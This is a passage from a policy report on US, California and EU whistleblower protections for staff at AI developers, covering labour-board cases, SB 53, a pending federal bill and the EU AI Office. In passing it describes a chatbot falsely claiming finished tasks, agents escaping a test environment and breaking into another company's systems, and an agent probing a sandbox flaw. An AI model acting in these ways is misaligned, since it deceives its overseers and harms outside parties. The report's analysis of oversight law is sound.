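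Employees can also lose protection by attacking their employer's product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a dispute with their station handed out leaflets criticising its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Employees can lose protection even if they mention the dispute. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), sandwich-shop workers campaigning for paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick staff. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not protect them.

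Suppose Nadia and three fellow testers write to management that the chatbot falsely reports that it has finished tasks and could harm users. The Act probably does not protect that letter. It probably would protect them if they wrote instead that the launch date forces them to work 80-hour weeks and approve tests they had no time to run. They therefore have a reason, as they do under securities law, to describe the danger to users as something else, in this case a problem with their working conditions. Protection for the signatories of a collective appeal, such as the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, would also depend on whether the appeal concerned their working conditions.

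Forming a union would not give the testers a say over the launch itself. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on staff. A court would probably treat a decision to release a model the same way.

### The SpaceX letter

The eight engineers SpaceX fired over their 2022 open letter, who won the November 2026 ruling on arbitration, had first filed charges with the Board in November 2022. The letter called Musk's public behaviour a distraction and an embarrassment, and asked the company to apply its harassment policy to everyone. Such a letter is easier to connect to working conditions than one about unsafe rockets would have been. The Board's general counsel, who decides which charges to prosecute, issued a complaint on 3 January 2024. The complaint began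 the case and was not a finding that SpaceX had broken the law.

SpaceX sued the agency the next day, arguing that the Constitution did not allow Congress to restrict the president's power to remove the Board's members and judges. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, paused the Board's case in May 2024. In August 2025 it upheld injunctions against Board proceedings involving SpaceX and two other companies. According to the National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026), the court found the restrictions on removal likely unconstitutional.

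The case ended over a different question, whether the Board had authority over SpaceX at all. SpaceX argued that it fell under the Railway Labor Act, a 1926 law for railways and airlines administered by a separate agency, the National Mediation Board. Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel under President Biden, rejected the argument. After President Trump fired her in January 2025, SpaceX raised it again, as the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026) reports. On 21 May 2025, her acting successor asked the National Mediation Board for its opinion.

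The National Mediation Board agreed with SpaceX on 14 January 2026, in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). It reasoned that "space transport includes air travel" on the way to space, and that anyone could email the company to try to buy a trip. The engineers had argued that Congress never gave the board authority over commercial spaceflight and that SpaceX carried only "hand-picked customers".

The labour board's regional director then dismissed the charges in a letter dated 6 February, according to *US decides SpaceX is like an airline*. The engineers had filed the charges 39 months earlier, and the Board never decided whether SpaceX had fired them unlawfully. In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed a pending SpaceX appeal, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026).

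The Board had already dropped a second case against SpaceX in December 2025, over confidentiality rules and other terms in its severance and arbitration agreements. For whistleblowers, this may be the greater loss, because a ruling could have helped employees elsewhere challenge agreements like those OpenAI used to give departing staff.

### What the SpaceX decision means for xAI staff

The Railway Labor Act protects workers who organise a union but does not broadly protect other joint action, as the Los Angeles Times notes. SpaceX employees who together protest about excessive hours without trying to form a union may therefore have no protection under federal labour law.

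SpaceX acquired xAI within weeks of the mediation agency's opinion, which dealt with SpaceX's transport business. No agency or court has publicly ruled on which law covers xAI's staff. When an airline owns a separate company, the mediation agency traditionally considers whether the company's employees do work that airline employees usually do, and how much the airline controls them. Training a chatbot is not airline work, so xAI's staff have a good argument that the labour board still protects them. The argument is weaker if SpaceX employs them directly, because the Railway Labor Act covers an airline's own employees.

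Even if they won the argument, it could take them months. In a July 2025 memo, the acting general counsel told the labour board's regional offices to refer such questions to the mediation agency, which took nearly eight months to decide the one about SpaceX. An xAI tester who organises a protest today can't know in advance which law applies. She could use California's whistleblower statute, as Kim did, but she would again need to suspect a violation of law.

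### Google's dismissals in 2019 and 2024

In 2018, Google's employees changed the company's plans through joint protest, without making a legal claim. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The employees had considerable bargaining power because competitors were eager to hire AI engineers.

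Google responded differently to later protests. In 2019 employees petitioned it not to work for US Customs and Border Protection, and others objected when it hired a consultancy known for opposing unions. In November Google fired four activists, saying they had broken its data-security rules, for example by searching colleagues' documents and calendars. In December it fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice about employees' labour rights that appeared when colleagues visited the consultancy's website.

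All five took their cases to the Board. In December 2020 its general counsel issued a complaint about the firing of Spiers and Laurence Berland. The agency at first rejected the claims of the remaining three, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, who had protested against the border contract, but it reversed itself in 2021, after President Biden had replaced the general counsel. The law and the facts had not changed, so the workers' protection depended largely on who was general counsel. The workers later settled privately with Google, so the Board did not rule on whether employees may jointly oppose a customer.

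Rivers, Waldman and Duke also sued Google in a California court in 2021. They argued that the phrase "don't be evil" in Google's code of conduct was part of their employment contract, and that they had been following it when they protested.

In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The workers filed a charge saying they had protested over their working conditions. Google said they had occupied offices and disrupted their colleagues' work.

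Their charge has two weaknesses. They objected mainly to how a customer might use the product, although they could argue that employees have an interest in what their labour is used for. They also occupied company property, and in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) the Supreme Court denied protection to strikers who had seized a factory. Some of the people Google fired said they had taken no part in the sit-ins, which would give them a better case on the second point. The Board has published no decision on the charge, and the protest did not end the contract.

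### The Board's loss of its quorum

Baig could move his claim from the Labor Department to a federal court, but workers who rely on the National Labor Relations Act have no such option. The NLRB's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the year to September 2025 explains that the Act gives them no right to sue for a violation, so the agency is their "only recourse". If the agency can't act, they have no way to enforce their rights under the Act.

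The Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. In January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, which left two. A court briefly reinstated her, but the Supreme Court let the removal stand while she challenged it. Brookings' *Tracking National Labor Relations Board actions through its administrative data* describes how regional offices kept investigating charges and judges kept holding hearings. But an employer that lost before a judge could delay the outcome, even with a weak case, by appealing to a Board that was unable to rule. Even when the Board can rule, it needs a court to enforce its orders.

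The Board issued 86 decisions in contested cases that year, 67% fewer than the year before. It regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, when two new members took office, according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). The Board nearly lost its quorum again that summer. Proskauer (2026) reports that David Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August and that the Senate did not confirm him for another term, along with a third Republican, until 7 August.

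A president may now find it easier to cause another such gap. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Court did not rule on the labour board, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". Wilcox could still argue that the Board mostly decides cases, as a court does. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* describes that argument as unlikely to succeed.

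The ruling may also weaken SpaceX's constitutional argument. If the president can remove Board members at will, employers can no longer object that members are protected from removal, although they can still object to such protections for the agency's judges. The Board might then face fewer injunctions but have less independence from the White House.

Even with a quorum, the Board may not be sympathetic to workers. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the Board's enlarged Republican majority, in its first reversal of precedent, ended tests that had given workers leeway for outbursts during protected activity. An engineer who swears at an executive in a meeting about overwork now has less protection. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that the dismissal rate for workers' charges against employers was 10.7 percentage points higher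 from January 2025 to April 2026 than in 2024. Weaker charges could explain part of that increase, but the agency had also lost staff and changed its procedures.

### A complaint about next week's release

Suppose the company fires Nadia and her three colleagues on 1 December 2026, a week before the launch, for the letter about their hours. They file a charge the same day, which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. They must send in their evidence within two weeks and then wait for an investigator. The Board has said that its agents "may not be able to begin new investigative work for months", in a statement quoted by Ogletree Deakins.

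In the year to September 2025, regional offices took an average of 258 days to decide whether a charge had merit. At that pace, the four would get a decision in mid-August 2027, eight months after the launch, and it would settle only whether the agency would take up their case. OpenAI took about seven weeks to replace the model it shelved in September 2026, so a developer working at that speed could replace a model five times while the four waited.

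The last stages can take much longer. LRI (2026), a labour-relations consultancy, calculated how old charges are when they settle.

| Stage | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| NLRB's target for deciding whether a charge has merit | 100 | 3.3 |
| NLRB's actual average, year to September 2025 | 258 | 8.5 |
| SpaceX's referral to the National Mediation Board | 238 | 7.8 |
| Median age of a charge at settlement under the current leadership, according to LRI | 657 | 21.6 |
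| Same median before 2021, according to LRI | 279 | 9.2 |
| SpaceX letter case, from charges to dismissal | about 1,180 | 39 |

The 2025 figures partly reflect a backlog, and the agency may get faster as it clears old cases. But even its 100-day target would be too slow for a launch planned for the following week.

The Act does let the agency seek a faster remedy by asking a federal judge for a temporary injunction, which may put workers back in their jobs while the case continues. In the year to September 2025, the public filed 19,754 charges of unfair labour practices, and the agency authorised 12 such requests. An early injunction could bring the four testers back in time to warn about the next version of the chatbot, but it could not delay the launch, because the Act gives the judge no power over what the company sells.

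## California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which includes whistleblower rules for the staff of AI developers. The rules took effect in January 2026, too late to protect Kim. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people and more kinds of warning, but it was still pending in November 2026. To address the problem Kim and Nadia faced, both measures cover some warnings about dangers that break no law.

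### Who may report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known as of January 2026 to have crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was large. xAI has probably become large since then, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards its total.

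Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

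The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee" who reports, with reasonable cause, that the company has breached these duties or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

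A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
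- escaping the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that this leaves out a cyberattack directed by a human, however large, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be such an incident, so LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security. The definition could also cover only part of the safety team, and courts may have to decide. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and find faults, but contractors are not covered unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

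Section 1102.5, the general statute Kim is using, still protects other employees who report any violation of state or federal law. SB 53 adds to the violations they can report. If a large developer publishes a promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, an accountant who finds out can report it.

Kim would have had a better case under SB 53. He warned that Grok could give users workable guidance on biological weapons, which is one of the dangers the law lists. His warnings after he joined the safety team would probably have qualified, if he had reasonable cause to fear harm on that scale. His warnings in January 2025, when he ran a data platform, might not have.

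### The anonymous channel and the fast injunction

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and breaches inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The reports therefore reach people who can stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, the board can reverse leadership's decisions. But directors who receive reports quarterly could read a warning after the launch, since OpenAI took only seven weeks to replace the model it shelved in September 2026.

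LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If the company identifies her and retaliates, she could have no claim even though she used the channel as the law intended.

An employee who does have a claim can sue under the contributing-factor test, and the company must rebut her claim with clear and convincing evidence. The court may award her lawyers' fees. She can also ask for a temporary injunction as soon as she files. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, which is much easier than meeting the usual standard for an early injunction. The judge must also consider whether her treatment will deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The injunction could return a dismissed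 tester to her job before a launch, but it would not postpone the launch.

SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, and federal law would probably override such a ban. SB 53 also leaves California's $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation unchanged.

### The late amendments and the case for narrow coverage

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, introduced a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Unlike SB 53, that bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's risks as employees. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists Assembly amendments from 5 September 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

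The narrowing can mislead employees. An engineer who hears about California's new AI whistleblower law may assume it protects her, warn the attorney general about a legal but dangerous model, and learn in court that she was never a covered employee. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

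There is a reasonable case for narrow coverage. LawAI, which mostly criticizes the limits, accepts that the people responsible for safety incidents are probably the best judges of the risks, so their reports should be better informed. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists has to sort useful warnings from mistaken ones, and a developer may worry that staff with partial knowledge will send its secrets to the government.

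But the requirement of reasonable cause already filters out many poor reports. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to what people know, since the engineer who built a test environment may know more about its flaws than the manager responsible for risk. The casualty threshold is even harder to defend, because an employee has to estimate how many people a new kind of system might hurt. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects warnings of serious harm to even one person.

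### What California can do with a report

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53's safety duties, and only against a large developer. The penalty depends on how serious the breach is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not expressly let the attorney general delay or withdraw a model.

The state's Unfair Competition Law might fill that gap. If a developer released a model without the safeguards its framework required, the attorney general could argue that the release was an unlawful business practice and ask a court to keep the model off the market until the safeguards were in place. This would be a new use of the law, and a judge might decide that the legislature meant the penalty to be the only remedy.

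The state can do much less when an employee reports a danger that breaks no rule. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

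SB 53 sets high thresholds for reporting critical safety incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack to the state as a critical safety incident. The law counts loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries are known. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

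### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came from an outside nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's published framework required such a model to have safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If that was right, OpenAI broke SB 53, which makes it unlawful for a developer not to comply with its published framework.

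OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project based its complaint on documents OpenAI had published, but it could not see how OpenAI's staff had understood the requirement before the launch, or everything their tests had shown about the model's autonomy. An employee who knew could give the attorney general that evidence, which could decide a dispute about ambiguous wording. She would have legal protection, whatever her job, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had violated its framework.

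A company can avoid another such dispute by rewriting its framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety law for the largest developers that takes effect in January 2027, had no whistleblower section when the governor signed it in December 2025. Staff in New York have less need for one than staff in California did, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers independent contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the employer has broken no law.

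Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act in much the same way, effective January 2025, so an employee there has some protection when she warns about a danger that breaks no law, regardless of what the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, provides. But few frontier developers have their main research staff in Illinois, and California's general statute still protects only reports of illegal conduct.

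Utah came close to adding a whistleblower right to sue in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator and former Google employee, included the right in a safety bill that passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back next session.

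### What the federal bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any employer, with no computing or revenue threshold. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, after he questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements.

The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. It would also protect those who report a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

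Sayidali and colleagues point out that "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal civil servants, where courts have used it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A safety researcher can answer these questions more easily than whether a model would hurt more than 50 people.

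Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could move the case to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, other damages and her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a line of whistleblower laws that each cover a single industry, such as nuclear power in 1978 and, later, airlines.

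| | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which dangers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific danger to which the employer fails to respond appropriately |
| Which violations | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
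| First judge | State court | Labor Department |
| Lost pay | Single | Double |
| Forced arbitration | Not addressed | Barred |

The federal bill uses the procedure from AIR21, the aviation law, but omits the duty to notify a safety regulator. The Labor Department would have to notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer, so no safety regulator would automatically learn about a dangerous model.

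The procedure S. 1792 borrows from AIR21 may also carry over AIR21's 90-day deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor. The bill sets much longer limits for going to court, but a worker must complain to the department first. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline, someone who waits four months may lose her claim. New claims would also go to OSHA, which was already slow.

### A model that may escape

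Suppose Nadia moves to a large frontier developer, where she tests an AI agent's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed set of computers that should have no route to the internet. She notices the agent probing a flaw in the sandbox and warns her manager that the agent may escape and break into other companies' systems. She expects stolen data and expensive repairs, but no deaths or injuries. The company fires her the next morning.

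SB 53 probably covers someone in Nadia's job, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers it lists. But without casualties, she needs to foresee more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. Even damage on that scale might not be enough, because the danger must be to "public health or safety".

She has a better chance if the company broke its own framework. If it had promised to inspect every sandbox before a hacking test and didn't inspect this one, she could report a violation without predicting any harm. If it had promised only to use "appropriate containment", she would have little to report. A developer that writes a vague framework leaves its staff with less protection.

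S. 1792 would suit Nadia's warning better, since it has no casualty threshold. An agent that is already probing a particular flaw is a specific danger, and an attack on outside computers could threaten public safety or national security. The company's lawyers would probably focus on the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Nadia gave her warning only one day earlier, so they could say that the company had not yet failed to respond. She could answer that she reasonably believed her managers were ignoring the problem. She would be safer if she had waited for them to refuse and then complained again, but that gives employees a bad incentive to wait when the agent may get out overnight.

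She could avoid that argument if the flaw also let an outsider reach the model, or let the agent copy itself to a computer from which someone could take it. That would be a security lapse, and the bill protects her for reporting one however the company responded. A flaw that let the agent send out commands while the model stayed safely on the company's servers would be much harder to describe as a security lapse.

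Nadia might get her job back sooner under SB 53, the narrower law, because it offers a temporary injunction. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require the company to repair the sandbox.

### The gaps its supporters want to close

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from it. They argue that no comparable federal law makes a whistleblower prove both that a danger exists and that the employer responded inadequately, and that a company could cite almost any gesture as a response. LawAI is more favourable and considers the bill's most important feature to be its protection of warnings about dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues' objection is strong, because the phrase brings back a dispute about the company's conduct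 that the danger standard was supposed to avoid.

They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reported only that her company had broken its SB 53 framework would have to rely on California law. If an arbitration clause kept that claim out of court, the federal ban on forced arbitration would not help her.

Another gap concerns outside evaluators. Developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. A researcher at such an organisation might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results, but the bill probably wouldn't protect her because she doesn't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with written permission to use a non-public system. SB 53 and S. 1792 also don't list independent evaluators among the people an employee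 may report to, so the three researchers who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation would have had difficulty relying on either text.

Some of the proposals respond to how AI developers pay and hire. Double back pay may not include unvested equity, which can be worth more than a researcher's salary, and the bill does not mention threats to a foreign employee's visa. Gitau and colleagues also want a temporary injunction, protection for whistleblowers who go public when other routes have failed, and a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's law.

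### From the first draft to the end of the Congress

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to support the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which is responsible for it, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The bill had not passed by June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended coverage to contractors, although the original bill, S. 1792, already covered independent contractors.

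The Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure lets the Senate skip its usual steps, but any senator can block it. It can work for whistleblower bills, and the Congressional Record shows the Senate considering one for federal contractors in April 2026. Grassley's bill was still pending in November, so his attempt had failed.

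Opponents of federal AI rules have mostly argued against broader bills than this one. A week or two before Grassley's attempt, Republican Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a committee to study the technology before Congress imposed open-ended duties. His concern applies less to S. 1792, which would not require developers to build anything. But S. 1792 defines AI very broadly and has no size threshold, so a small medical software company could face claims under it.

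Employers could also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. A company that overruled an engineer's judgement of a model's dangers would risk a lawsuit if it later dismissed her for poor work. An employee who expected to be dismissed might also raise a safety warning to protect herself, much as Meta says Baig did. Federal experience with the phrase partly answers the objection about vagueness. The bill does not fully answer the objection about self-protective warnings, although the company would win if it could prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

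On 4 June 2026, two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which included separate whistleblower protections. They later split it into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them at once. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the largest models, was waiting for a committee hearing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a safety bill had also stalled by the end of September.

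The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Grassley or another member would then have to reintroduce S. 1792 under a new number, and it would start again in committee. The defence bill could still have carried his amendment into law before that date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described negotiations over that bill as continuing on 1 December, with much of the attention on AI chip exports to China.

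Democrats will control both chambers in January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass S. 1792 over determined opposition. Three Republicans sponsored it in 2025.

### How Congress could remove California's rules

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump, by executive order, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

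An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation can lead a state to weaken its own law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled.

The Great American AI Act draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act is more specific, with one clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes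 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Protection from retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's whistleblower section might survive. But much of its value comes from the state safety duties that employees can report a company for breaking. If federal law displaced those duties, the section would protect only covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. The loss would be smaller if Congress replaced the duties with similar ones, because Section 1102.5 already protects Californians who report violations of federal law. S. 1792, if it passed, would extend that protection to the whole country.

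Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument is stronger for audits and incident reports than for whistleblowing, since a company can comply with every state's ban on retaliation by not retaliating. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's reply to the proposed three-year block: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

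On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. California could then keep SB 53 wherever it protected the public better than federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

For employees who want to affect a release, the most important part of the FRONTIER Act may be its enforcement powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A warning like Nadia's could then reach an official able to stop the work, if she could show that the risk was both imminent and catastrophic. But Trump, who in September called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", could veto the bill. If it became law, his commerce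 secretary would decide whether to use the power.

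## Reports to the EU AI Office, and the British disclosure law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power like the one the FRONTIER Act would give the US commerce secretary. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, runs an anonymous reporting channel for insiders. An employee can therefore directly warn officials who have authority over the product, without first losing her job or suing anyone.

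### What the Commission can do to a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, even one "in a third country", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological weapons and loss of control among the risks.

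Under Article 55, failing to assess and reduce a systemic risk is a breach, so a tester who warns that her company has ignored one has usually reported a violation as well as a danger. But the article covers only the most advanced models and large-scale harm. It probably wouldn't cover Nadia's homework chatbot, which claims to have finished tasks it never attempted.

The Commission can act in stages:

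1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the information falls short or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses these demands.

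*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $150 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

Article 93 does not expressly require a breach before a model can be withdrawn, so the Commission could argue that a serious danger is enough. No court has ruled on that reading, and a developer that lost its European market would almost certainly challenge it.

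According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider, and it may use its formal powers if the dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns.

### From an anonymous report to a demand for documents

The European Commission's AI Act Whistleblower Tool opened in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to submit a report and documents in any EU language without giving their names, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

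Suppose a tester in the Paris office of an American developer learns that the company has skipped part of the adversarial testing for a model it is about to release. She sends the AI Office the test log on Tuesday 1 December 2026. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Office must confirm receipt within seven working days, by 10 December, and tell her within 14 working days, by 21 December, whether it is competent to handle the case. She should hear what it has done by early March, or by June in exceptional circumstances.

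None of these deadlines requires the Office to act against the model. The Office could move faster, but if it took the full three months, the developer might already have replaced the model.

The tester's log would be most useful at the first formal stage. Officials could use it to ask for a particular record, and notice if the company left that record out, instead of asking broad questions about testing and relying largely on the company's answers. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

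Few outsiders have an equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public, but complainants must give their names and cannot use it for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, but they must also identify themselves.

### The first requests, and the powers not yet used

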